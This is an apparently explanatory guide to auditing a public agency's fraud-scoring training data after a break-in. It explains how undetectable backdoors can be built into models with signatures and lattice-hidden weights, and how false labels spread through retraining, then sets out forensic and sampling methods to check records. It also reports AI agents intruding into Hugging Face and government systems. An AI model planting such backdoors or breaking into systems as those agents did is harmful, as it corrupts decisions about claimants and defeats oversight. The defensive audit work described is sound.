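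The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The company adds a routine that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the model's answer. A tester without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, so testing will not find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof covers only testers who can submit inputs and see the outputs. Somebody who reads the model's code might notice the signature routine.

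The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers so that they look random in every direction except a secret one, along which they bunch at regular intervals. Finding that direction is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers also rely on for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Spectral methods cannot find it unless they can solve those problems. Unlike with the first backdoor, anyone who sees an original input and its altered version can work out the key.

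Both results concern attackers who control the training, such as the agency's suppliers or an intruder on its training server. They do not apply to an intruder who can only alter claims. For that case, Kaneko proves a result that favours the defender. If training on labelled examples plants a trigger rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker cannot plant it either.

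Kaneko's experiments followed this pattern. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacked models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on secret weights for all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and an agency with no known intrusion has none. The proof also does not cover attacks that pass information through something other than the labels, such as poisoned inputs tailored to a secret key.

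Several defences remain possible despite the impossibility results. If an agency trains its own model on a secure server with its own random numbers, nobody has the chance to plant either backdoor. If a contractor does the training, proof that the contractor ran the right program on the right data is not enough, because the second backdoor requires tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply those numbers or that several parties generate them together. Further training on clean data is a weaker defence, because they also show how to build a network that such training does not change.

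They also propose averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, rejects averaging as a defence against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt the answers for every input near the chosen one.

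The 2024 paper instead tries to remove backdoors without finding them. Its motivating example is a model that the US tax authority buys to screen tax returns, in which a secret change to the way an address is written makes a fraudulent return look honest. The method runs the model on randomized inputs instead of the suspicious one and works out the answer from the results. For example, suppose a program that adds two numbers is wrong 15% of the time. The user can have the program add a random number to the first number, subtract the same random number from the second, and then add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right total. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular sum gains nothing, because the program is almost never given that sum.

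The proofs for models require the true answers to follow a fairly simple rule, such as one close to a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Addition has an exact rule that lets the user recombine the answers, but benefit fraud may not follow any rule simple enough for the proofs to apply. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

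## Establishing what an intruder could have changed

On 20 June the invented agency learns that an intruder has broken into its systems, but it doesn't yet know whether he altered any claims. The first stage of the audit is to work out what he could have altered. This limits how many claims the agency has to check and shows which of its models he could have affected.

### Stopping the flow and copying the evidence

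The agency starts by quarantining incoming data and switching off automatic retraining. Councils can keep sending their monthly files. If a scheduled retraining went ahead at the end of June, the new model could learn from anything the intruder did up to that day, including changes made after 31 May, the cutoff for model B.

Next, staff copy whatever the audit may need: models A and B, the snapshots of 31 March and 31 May, the dataset in its present state, the cleaning and training code, and every log. They hash the copies and store them on a system that no account on the affected network can reach. They should also keep the old keys after replacing them, because they will need the old public key to check the signature on the March manifest and the old encryption key to open any backups encrypted with it.

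Routine deletion has to stop on the same day. Suppose the agency keeps nightly backups for 30 days and database logs for 60. On 20 June, its oldest backup dates from 21 May and its oldest log entry from 21 April. The logs for the first 18 days of the exposure window are already gone, and another day's entries will be lost every night until someone turns deletion off.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain an attack, because containment can destroy evidence. The agency can safely pause imports and retraining first, since that destroys nothing. It should then copy the evidence before shutting the intruder out, unless the intruder is still changing claims. In that case, it should shut the intruder out immediately and accept that it may lose some evidence.

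### Fixing the exposure window

An intruder may have entered before he left his first trace in the logs. Suppose the agency finds a suspicious login on 12 April and learns that he came in through a flaw in remote-access software it had installed on 3 April. He could have used the flaw on any day from 3 April, so the window opens on that date. The agency also has to look for other ways in. If it found that he had used a caseworker's stolen password in February, model A would be suspect too.

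The window closes once the agency has shut every known way in, replaced the passwords and keys, rebuilt the affected servers and confirmed that the intruder has gone. This will be later than 20 June, when staff found him, because he may have created a second account that still works after they close the first. Any claim that changes before the window closes goes on the list.

Different systems can have different windows, since an intruder who reached the web server may have needed another week to reach the claims database. If the agency can't establish when the intruder reached the database, it should use the web server date for both.

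### Listing the accounts that could write

The agency then lists every account that could have written to claims, labels, processing code or manifests during the window. The list has to be based on the permissions in force from April to June, which may differ from today's. It also has to include accounts that could grant permissions, because an administrator could have given another account access to the claims for an hour and then revoked it. Accounts used by suppliers' engineers and automated programs belong on the list, as do those of the agency's own staff.

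| Account | What it could change | Record that might contradict a false change |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Claims and labels in one office | Letters and payments to claimants |
| Late-results program | Labels on council claims | The councils' own files |
| Engineer with access to the cleaning code | Any claim, the next time the code runs | Copy of the approved code held elsewhere |
| Database administrator | Any claim, and the database's own log | Copy of the log at another organisation |
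| Signing program | Manifests | Hashes lodged with the audit office |

Suppose investigators establish that the intruder controlled the late-results program's account, and that the server running the program also held a database administrator's password. Nothing shows that he used the password, but he could have, and an administrator can write to any claim. The agency therefore can't use account permissions to rule out any part of the dataset, and has to narrow the search by date.

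### Comparing the data with the last snapshot before the window

The snapshot of 31 March predates the window by three days. Once its hash matches the manifest the agency stored externally, a program compares the snapshot claim by claim with the present dataset. Suppose the agency drops its oldest claims as new ones arrive, so the dataset held a million claims on both dates. Leaving out the ordinary work of 1 and 2 April, the program finds 20,000 new claims and 70,000 changed ones, which make up the 90,000. It also finds that 20,000 claims have disappeared.

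This comparison misses changes that the intruder later reversed. The intruder could have changed 100 labels in May, waited for the agency to train model B, and restored the correct labels in June. The March and June versions would then agree, although model B had learned the false labels. The agency therefore also compares the March snapshot with the one from 31 May, which contains the data that model B learned from. If changes came at an even pace, about 67,000 of the 90,000 would have been in place by 31 May. The other 23,000 would have come too late to affect model B, but they could affect its successor.

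To explain the differences, the agency needs the database's transaction log, which records each change with the time, the account, and the old and new values. An administrator could edit the copy on the agency's own server. Suppose an outside organisation received another copy within seconds of each change and kept all of it. The 90,000 claims might then divide like this:

| What the outside log records | Claims |
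|---|---|
| A change by an account that the intruder could not have used | 76,000 |
| A change by the late-results program or the administrator | 13,700 |
| No change at all | 300 |

Staff start with the 300 claims that changed without a log entry. Somebody may have edited the database files directly or switched off logging, though a copying fault could also be responsible. The late-results program probably made most of the 13,700 changes during its normal work, and staff can use another program to compare them with the councils' results files. The remaining 76,000 are the least suspicious, but the log can't show that they are true. All 90,000 therefore stay in the audit, and staff use the log to decide the order in which to check them against outside records.

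Deletions need the same treatment. If the agency's retention rule explains 19,950 of the missing claims, the remaining 50 deserve attention before almost anything else, because deleting a few dozen records can change a model's results for a small group.

An edit to the cleaning code would look like routine work in the log, so the agency also has to compare the code that ran with the approved version.

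### When logs are missing or nobody knows the start date

Without the outside copy, the agency would have only its own log, which starts on 21 April and which the intruder could have edited. Finding nothing suspicious in it would prove little. Even if he had left the log alone and made all his changes on a single day, picked at random from the 78, there would be a 23% chance that the day was one of the 18 the log doesn't cover.

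The agency can make up for part of the missing log by rebuilding the data. It starts from the March snapshot, adds the files that the councils and the contractor sent, runs the approved code, and compares the result with the 31 May snapshot. If a claim differs, something other than the files and the code caused the difference. The intruder may also have had access to the stored files, so the agency should ask the senders for fresh copies.

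Rebuilding works for the 400,000 claims that came from councils and the contractor. The agency has to check the 600,000 from its own case system against traces such as payments and letters. If someone used a caseworker's account to relabel a claim "fraud" in May but the payments never stopped, somebody has to explain why. Any difference nobody can explain stays on the list as suspect.

An unknown start date does more harm. The agency should start the window on a date when the intruder can't have been inside, such as the day it installed the server from scratch, and not at the first entry in its log, because the intruder may have arrived before the log begins. If it has no such date, it can work through several assumed ones. Moving the start from 3 April back to 31 December would add as many as 107,000 new or changed claims at the same pace of work, and the agency could no longer assume that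 model A was clean. Even if its hash still matches, an older snapshot helps only if it was taken before the intruder got in.

### How false records spread

By June, the agency may have copied a false claim into many other places. Some of the copies are hard to recognise because they contain only totals or averages. For example, a table of refusal rates by district keeps a false rate even after the claims behind it are corrected. Staff have to follow the provenance links forward from each corrected claim and recalculate every table that used it, starting with the tables closest to the claims so that no table takes its numbers from one that is still wrong.

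Backups made during the intrusion also contain the alterations. The agency's 30 nightly backups go back only to 21 May, so all of them are suspect. Restoring the newest would bring back most of the intruder's changes, and only the March snapshot is old enough to exclude them.

Importing data from other agencies can undo a correction. Suppose the tax office copied the benefits agency's records in May, including a false birth date. The benefits agency corrects the date in June, but in July it imports the tax office's monthly file, which overwrites the correct date with the false one. The benefits agency should tell every recipient of its data which claims it has corrected, and wait to import their files until they have made the same corrections.

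An intruder can also reach one body's records through another's systems. In November 2025 attackers broke into IT systems shared by three London councils. Computer Weekly's *'Sensitive' data stolen in Westminster City Council cyber attack* reported that they copied Westminster's data from an environment run by Kensington and Chelsea, which expected to need months to check fully what the attackers had taken. Westminster said the data was "not lost or deleted", which leaves open whether anyone had changed it. An agency that takes claims from councils should ask each one who hosts its data.

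Public text spreads the same way. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language programming wiki in May 2026. Anyone who copied the wiki for training while those edits were live would still have them, even if moderators later removed them all.

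Model B can produce misleading labels without any further action by the intruder, because it chooses which claims to investigate. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 claims are fraudulent, both in one small group and among everyone else, and that tampering has made model B send 25% of the group's claims to investigators, compared with 5% of other people's. Suppose also that the model picks claims no better than chance within each population and that investigators find every fraud in the claims they open.

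| Per 1,000 claims | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20 | 20 |
| Investigated | 250 | 50 |
| Frauds found and labelled | 5 | 1 |
| Frauds missed and labelled "correct" | 15 | 19 |

The next model would learn that fraud is five times as common in the group, even though no investigator made a mistake. A backdoor instead makes fraud look less common. If model B gives low scores to claims containing the trigger, the agency pays them without investigating and records them as "correct". The next model then also learns the backdoor from those labels.

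The logs for these labels show nothing suspicious, because honest staff entered them through their own accounts. The labels also keep accumulating after the intruder has gone, until the agency stops using model B to choose cases. The Coalition for Secure AI calls it essential to track which user inputs enter a system's future training data and what effect they have. A benefits agency should similarly record on each label whether a model picked the case and, if so, which version. Labels from randomly chosen cases, such as DWP's control group, do not have this bias.

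### The Coalition for Secure AI's playbook

The coalition's framework includes a sample playbook for training-data poisoning, in a format that security software can run. A program first scans the training data for shifts in distribution and unusual labels, and by default treats any data point that scores above 0.85 as anomalous. The playbook ends after a person reviews the scores, compares them with known poisoning patterns and judges how likely poisoning is.

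The playbook is for detection and would suit an agency with no known intrusion. It has no steps for stopping retraining, preserving evidence, establishing an exposure window, listing accounts or comparing snapshots. An agency that knows about a break-in should first work out what the intruder could have reached, then scan for anomalies. A detector raises far fewer false alarms when it screens only the claims in the exposure window. The 0.85 threshold also can't be reused across datasets, because its meaning depends on how the program calculates the score.

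The framework's general advice fills some of the gaps. Under it, responders copy the model's weights before containment, record every containment action, and keep a chain of custody, which documents who has held each piece of evidence. They then remove the poisoned data, roll the model back to a secure version, and test it before returning it to service. The advice doesn't explain how to find the poisoned data when a hundred false claims look like ordinary ones. Comparing snapshots and logs is meant to solve that problem.

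Other sample playbooks continue past detection. The one for false entries in an AI agent's memory, for example, includes steps to isolate the session, alert the response team, analyse the entries, delete or relabel them, and log the incident. The coalition could extend the poisoning playbook in the same way. An agency whose model scores rows of claims would still have to adapt the framework's incident plan, which covers language models, systems that retrieve documents, and AI agents.

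### What Hugging Face could rule out

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that it hosts). Its finding about its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) was stronger, because it had verified that they were clean.

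"No evidence of tampering" means only that nobody has found any, which would be true even if nobody had looked. Its value depends on how likely the checks were to reveal tampering if it had happened. Investigators have evidence that the data is intact if it passes a check that altered data would almost certainly fail, such as comparing every file's hash with one recorded before the intrusion.

Hugging Face made such a comparison for its software. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT firm noze, reports that the published images and packages matched their expected digests (hashes). This rules out alteration if the agent could not change the list of expected digests. The article also reports the conclusion that the hosted models and datasets were unaffected, but it describes no comparable check for them.

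The company's engineers published that technical timeline on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs on an outside machine and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. They concluded that the agent had accessed five customer datasets and some records of search queries, and had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

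That conclusion depends partly on how complete the recovered logs were. The agent had administrator rights on the outside machine and could have deleted log entries there, though an action inside Hugging Face should also appear in the company's own logs.

The agent obtained permission to write to Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, a review found no unauthorised changes to the code or to the automated processes that build it. The firm also reports that the agent read an internal database but never wrote to it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports only that Hugging Face found no database write from the machines it examined. This narrower version leaves open the possibility of a write from another machine, so an auditor should rely on it rather than on noze's. She should also note, as noze does, that these findings were Hugging Face's own and that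 no independent forensic team had yet confirmed them.

Hugging Face later corrected the length of the intrusion as well. Dubach explains that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but the agent spent only about two and a half of them inside the company's infrastructure. An agency that downloaded a dataset from the site that month could use the longer period to be safe. If it can obtain a copy from before 9 July, it can compare the two copies instead of relying on the company's findings.

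### What governments have reported

Officials in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have also disclosed intrusions in 2026. None of the public statements made up to early December reports altered training data.

| Target | Access or theft | Writing to systems | Integrity of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | An agent accessed public and non-public files, but no individual medical data | Files written to an internal server | Government says the system was not compromised |
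| NEXCOL export permits, Canada | At least 125,000 files stolen | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DWP, United Kingdom | "No evidence of customer data loss"; inquiry continues | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Australian portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It is the only one of the three where anyone has reported that an intruder wrote files. According to TechRadar, an OpenAI agent put files on an internal server, but what it wrote is not public, so the government's assurance is hard to assess. A temporary file in an empty folder would not affect the statistics, but if the agent could write to the folder with the tables behind them, an auditor would want to compare those tables with earlier copies.

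Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November that intruders had broken into NEXCOL, its online system for export permits, and restored the service on 28 November. Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026) summarises a 2 December update in which the ministry said it had contacted everyone affected, about 4,600 people and organisations. Cybernews' *Hackers use AI to steal 125K sensitive files from Canadian government* reports that the foreign minister, Anita Anand, described the files as stolen. Stealing files requires only read access, so the number stolen is not evidence of whether the intruders could also change the permit records.

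The start of the Canadian intrusion is also unclear. Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system* quotes a statement from the government's chief information officer that officials had detected unauthorised activity on its networks over "the past several weeks". That is when officials noticed the activity, but the intruders may have been inside for longer. An exposure window that opened on 25 November would almost certainly be too short.

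The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attack on the night of 26 November and took services offline. The department described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The early December version of its notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, reports "no evidence of customer data loss" but says investigators are still trying to establish whether anyone accessed or removed information. The notice does not mention altered records or the models that score claims for fraud.

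The investigation was then only about a week old. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attack appeared to have involved AI tools, and he instructed DWP to commission an expert-led review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). The review could be more useful to people who rely on DWP's data if it covered alteration as well as theft.

DWP's recovery will also change the data. The department is allowing people to backdate some claims they could not make online, and staff are taking urgent changes by phone. It has also promised not to sanction anyone who missed an appointment because of the attack. A later comparison of snapshots would show a cluster of late entries and perhaps a dip in sanctions, either of which could look like tampering. If staff mark these records as they enter them, an auditor can explain most of the differences. She should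 still check marked records against the original calls or forms, because an intruder could add the same mark to a false record.

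## Checking records against trusted sources

The invented agency now has 90,000 new or changed claims to check, and it cannot tell from its logs whether they are true. It has to compare each claim with a trusted source, which is a separately held record such as a civil register or a paper original.

### Choosing a source

A trusted source is useful only if the intruder could not have altered it too. The agency should look for records on systems that none of the compromised accounts could reach, preferably in another organisation. It also has to find out where the information in those records came from. A register of births can expose a false date of birth in a claim because its dates come from parents and hospitals. A register that imports its dates from the agency every night would contain the same false date as the claim.

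| Entry in the claim | Possible trusted source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Register of births | Omits people born abroad |
| Earnings | Employers' payroll reports to the tax authority | Omits self-employed people |
| Weekly rent | Tenancy agreement, or the landlord's accounts | Slow to obtain |
| Any entry on a scanned claim | The paper original | Somebody has to fetch and read it |
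| Weekly award | The bank's record of payments | Shows what the agency paid, not what it owed |

The NSA recommends using only authoritative sources where possible, but a source that is authoritative about one fact can be unreliable about another. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the UK tax authority, used Home Office travel data in 2025 to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad. The data came mainly from details that passengers give before they travel, so it included people who had cancelled their trips. It covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to still be abroad.

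HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments. By April 2026 it had found 59% of the claims eligible and 38% fraudulent or incorrect. The travel data came from a separate department, and nobody suspected tampering. But the data recorded planned flights, and HMRC needed to know where people lived.

### When two sources are really one

Suppose the agency's payment system and its training dataset both copy dates of birth from a central database each night. If an intruder changes a date in that database, both copies contain the false date the next morning. The copies will match, but that is no evidence that the date is true.

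Taking a majority vote among sources can make this worse. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copy the third and add a few errors of their own. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers because it counts the third source's mistakes three times. Ignoring the two copies corrects two of those answers. For the other researcher, the three remaining sources each give a different employer, so the paper's method has to give more weight to the source that is most accurate elsewhere.

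Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Independent sources often agree on a true value, since there is only one, but they rarely make the same mistake. If each source is wrong with probability *ε*, and there are *n* equally likely false values, two independent sources give the same false value with probability *ε*²/*n*. For a date of birth with an error rate of 1% and 100 plausible wrong dates, that probability is one in a million. If one source copies everything from the other, the probability is 1%, or 10,000 times as high. An auditor who finds even a few identical wrong dates in two registers should count the registers as a single source for dates of birth.

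The same problem limits NSA's advice to rely on consensus for data collected from the web, for instance by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, unless the sites copy from one another.

A copy can still expose some tampering. If the intruder changed the date only in the training dataset, the payment system would still have the correct one. The auditor can trace both entries back to the last point they share. Comparing the entries can reveal changes made after that point, but not at or before it.

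HMRC's payroll records were a much better second source for checking its travel data, because they come from employers rather than airlines. In a 2024 pilot, staff looked for signs of continuing UK employment before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped the check in the 2025 rollout because it had only temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do it. It brought back a simpler version in the autumn, which cleared 22% of the matches.

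### Finding the same person in both records

If the claim and the register both contain a National Insurance number, a program can match on the number and compare the other entries. Official numbers usually identify people reliably. *Audit Finds the Social Security Administration’s Newborn Social Security Number Assignment* (2026), from the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), covers about 13.9 million numbers issued to newborns. It found 420 infants who appeared to have more than one number and whose records SSA had not linked. But an intruder could replace a claim's number with another person's, so the program should check that the names match before accepting the link.

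For older paper claims that have no number, probabilistic linkage estimates whether two records describe the same person from details that may contain errors. The standard method dates from a 1969 paper by Fellegi and Sunter. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, defines two probabilities for each field. *m* is the probability of an observation, such as matching surnames, if the records belong to the same person, and *u* is its probability if they belong to different people. The field's weight is log₂(*m*/*u*), and the program adds the weights of all the fields. The values below are invented.

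| Field | *m* for agreement | *u* for agreement | Weight if they agree | Weight if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.00004 | +14.58 | −5.64 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.89 | −4.32 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.00001 | +16.29 | −2.32 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |

If the register lists a million people and one of them is the claimant, each entry starts with odds of about one in a million, a weight of −19.93. Suppose one entry has the same date of birth, surname and sex as the claim but a different postcode. Its total weight is −19.93 + 14.58 + 8.89 + 0.99 − 2.32, or 2.21. The odds are therefore 2^2.21, about 4.6 to 1, which gives an 82% chance that this is the claimant, who has probably moved.

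Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* points out that a matching date of birth is much stronger evidence than a matching gender that two records describe the same person. But a mismatch on gender may be stronger evidence against a match than a mismatch on name, because people are more likely to enter names in different ways.

The program links pairs that score above one threshold, rejects those below another, and leaves the rest for a person to decide. Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, explains that for fixed error rates this rule leaves the fewest undecided pairs if the probabilities are right. Adding the weights also assumes that the fields vary independently. Relatives who live together share a surname and a postcode, so the method can overstate the chance that a father and son are the same person.

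Tampering can prevent the linkage of the very records the auditor needs to check. Suppose an intruder changed the date of birth in a claim, but everything else agrees with the register. The total falls to 0.60, a 60% chance of a match. A program that requires 95% would not link the two records, so nobody would compare the dates. If the auditor leaves the date of birth out of the linkage, the total is 6.24 and the chance of a match is 98.7%. The program then links the records, and comparing the dates reveals the false one. Claims that the program cannot link should count as unchecked, not as clean.

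### Comparing records as of the same date

A register changes as people move, marry and die, so the auditor has to compare a claim with the register as it stood when the caseworker made the decision. Suppose a claimant moved on 10 March but did not report the move until 2 May. A caseworker who decided her claim on 20 March may have used the old address, and today's register would contradict it. The auditor can explain the mismatch only if the register keeps both the date of each change and the date somebody recorded it.

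HMRC's programme shows how easily a check can use the wrong dates. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the 2025 rollout covered the previous five years. HMRC hadn't planned the change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made the matching more likely to flag claims for children born after the supposed absence.

### Sorting the mismatches

Each mismatch needs an explanation that the auditor can support with evidence from outside the claim.

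| Explanation | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage error | The register entry belongs to the claimant's son, who has the same name | A different National Insurance number |
| Lawful update | The rent rose from £110 to £118 in April | The landlord's letter about the increase |
| Clerical error | A caseworker typed 1915 instead of 1951 | The paper form has 1951, and the March snapshot already had 1915 |
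| Unexplained change | Somebody changed the date of birth on 9 May | No letter, call or form supports it |

The auditor should rule out linkage errors first, because the other explanations make sense only if both records describe the same person. These errors are common. SSA OIG's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) examined 30 reports from outside bodies that SSA's programs had failed to match with the Numident, its database of everyone with a Social Security number. Better matching rules, such as ones that allow small differences in names, could have matched all 30. SSA OIG chose those reports by judgement, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other failures had the same cause.

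Looser matching rules can miss tampering. If a program ignores a one-digit difference in a date of birth, it will also ignore an intruder's one-digit change. The agency can allow small differences when it looks for the right person's record, but it should then check that the entries under audit match exactly.

A clerical error can look exactly like tampering, but this intruder cannot have caused an error that was already in the March snapshot. An unexplained change is a reason to investigate the account that made it, but it does not prove tampering.

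### How often honest records disagree

Comparing records produces mismatches even when there has been no intruder. In 2006 SSA OIG reviewed 2,430 Numident records and found 136 with a discrepancy in the name, date of birth or citizenship, or a sign that the person might have died. It estimated that 4.1% of all 435 million records had such discrepancies. The share in the sample was higher, at 5.6%, presumably because the auditors drew more heavily on some groups. SSA OIG noted in a later audit that some of the inaccuracies arose because people had not updated their records.

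Records match less often when the comparison is between organisations. SSA OIG's *Report Finds SSA Could Improve the Administration of its Programs* (2026) counted 13.9 billion transactions with data from outside bodies between the 2021 and 2025 financial years. In 1.3 billion of them, the personal details did not match SSA's records.

Errors about deaths are less frequent. SSA posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them were wrong (SSA OIG, 2026).

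| Measured problem | Rate | Equivalent among 90,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns who appeared to have more than one number | 0.003% | 3 |
| Death records later found to be wrong | 0.22% | about 200 |
| Discrepancies in the Numident | 4.1% | about 3,700 |
| Data-exchange transactions that did not match | 9.4% | about 8,400 |

These rates measure different things, and none comes from a benefits agency's training data. The agency can measure its own normal mismatch rate by checking the 910,000 unchanged claims against the same register. Suppose that rate is 4%. If 250 of the 90,000 new or changed claims were false, their mismatch rate would rise to nearly 4.3%. Chance alone would typically move the rate by less than 0.07 percentage points, so the difference would be noticeable. But recent claims may have more mismatches than old ones for innocent reasons, such as delays in updating the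 register. A comparison with claims that changed in the same months of the previous year would be fairer.

### Deciding the labels again

No register records whether a claim deserved the label "fraud", so the agency has to ask caseworkers who had no part in the original decisions to decide a sample of claims again. They should not see the old label, the model's score or the reason for the check, because any of these could influence them. They should also work from the original letters, bank statements and forms. If an intruder raised the income in a claim but left its correct label unchanged, a reviewer who relied on the altered claim would think the label was wrong.

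The reviewers need the rules and evidence that applied at the time of the original decision. In HMRC's pilot, 54% of the matches that staff investigated turned out to be ineligible, compared with 38% in the 2025 rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this likely lowered the standard of evidence. The process differed in other ways too. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply to its letters, so an "ineligible" label could mean only that the person did not reply. A reviewer who phoned the same person a year later might reach a different decision even if nobody had tampered with the label.

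Experienced caseworkers also disagree about claims whose labels nobody has altered. Suppose two of them, working separately, would disagree about 8% of claims. If the intruder had changed 250 of the 90,000 labels, a sample of 1,070 would contain only about three altered labels, but caseworkers would dispute about 86 unaltered ones. The agency can measure the normal rate of disagreement by mixing in claims that caseworkers decided before the window opened. It then has to follow up each disputed label, for example by reading the claimant's decision letter. If the letter approved the claim and the label is "fraud", something changed after the letter was written.

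Disagreement rates make tampering easier to detect in small groups. If an intruder put false labels on 100 of the 150 claims in one group, reviewers who disagreed with 8% of honest labels and 92% of false ones would dispute 64% of the group's labels. At ten minutes a claim, the agency could review the whole group in about 25 hours.

### How many claims to check

A program can compare all 90,000 claims with an electronic register. At ten minutes per claim, staff would need 15,000 hours to check them against paper files or decide them again, so the agency needs to use a sample for that work.

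Suppose somebody altered *D* of the *N* claims and the auditor draws *n* at random. She misses any particular altered claim with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance that she misses all of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*. To find at least one with confidence *C*, she sets this equal to 1 − *C* and solves for *n*. A small correction allows for the fact that she never draws the same claim twice:

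*n* ≈ (1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2)

If 250 of 90,000 claims have been altered, an auditor needs to check a random sample of about 1,070 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since [1 − 0.05^(1/250)] × [90,000 − 249/2] = 0.01191 × 89,875.5 ≈ 1,070.

This assumes that every check of an altered claim reveals the alteration. Vets face the same problem when they test a herd with an imperfect test. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal health service, gives a version with the chance *δ* that a check succeeds:

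*n* ≈ (1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*δD* − 1)/2) / *δ*

Suppose the linkage finds the right person 95% of the time, the register exposes the false entry in 90% of those cases, and staff recognise 90% of the exposed entries as suspicious. All three steps must succeed, so *δ* is the product of the three rates, 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%.

| Altered claims | Total claims | Perfect checks needed | Checks needed at 77% | Staff hours at 77% |
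|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90,000 | 1,070 | 1,390 | 230 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 2,650 | 3,450 | 575 |
| 25 | 90,000 | 10,160 | 13,200 | 2,200 |
| 250 | 1,000,000 | 11,910 | 15,470 | 2,580 |

Finding a fixed number of altered claims requires checking a roughly fixed share of the total. In an APHIS example, a herd has ten infected animals and the test detects 86% of infections. A vet needs to test 59 animals in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, about 30% in both cases. If 10% of the herd is infected instead, testing 33 animals is enough for any large herd.

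Auditors who usually estimate error rates may therefore sample far too few claims. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error if 1% of claims are wrong. If 250 of the 90,000 claims were altered, the chance of including at least one of them is 57%, and if 100 were altered, it is only 28%.

The formula also assumes that checks miss alterations at random. If the intruder changed rents and the register doesn't record rents, every check will miss every alteration, however large the sample. The calculation leaves out false alarms too, so staff have to investigate each mismatch until they can explain it.

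### What a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose the auditor checks 1,070 of the 90,000 claims without error and finds no alterations. If 250 claims had been altered, she would have had only a 5% chance of missing them all. The chance would have been 30% with 100 altered claims and 74% with 25. Since a few dozen altered claims can be enough to change a model's results for a small group, a clean sample of this size is good evidence against widespread tampering but poor evidence against a targeted attack.

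Nor does 95% confidence mean a 95% chance that the data is clean. That depends on how likely tampering was before the check. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the calculation for animal disease, where *P* is the earlier probability that there is none and *S* is the chance that the survey would have found it:

probability of no disease after a clean survey = *P* / (1 − *S*(1 − *P*))

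Suppose, for simplicity, that the intruder altered either 250 claims or none. If the auditor thought both equally likely before sampling, a clean sample with *S* = 95% raises the probability that none were altered from 50% to 95%. If she was already 90% sure of tampering because of the logs, the same sample raises that probability from 10% to only 69%.

A second kind of check can raise the chance of exposing the intruder. If comparing rents with tenancy agreements has a 70% chance and relabeling the records has a 60% chance, together they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.4), provided the checks are independent. Comparing the rents with two copies of the same landlord's list would still give a chance of about 70%.

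### Choosing where to look

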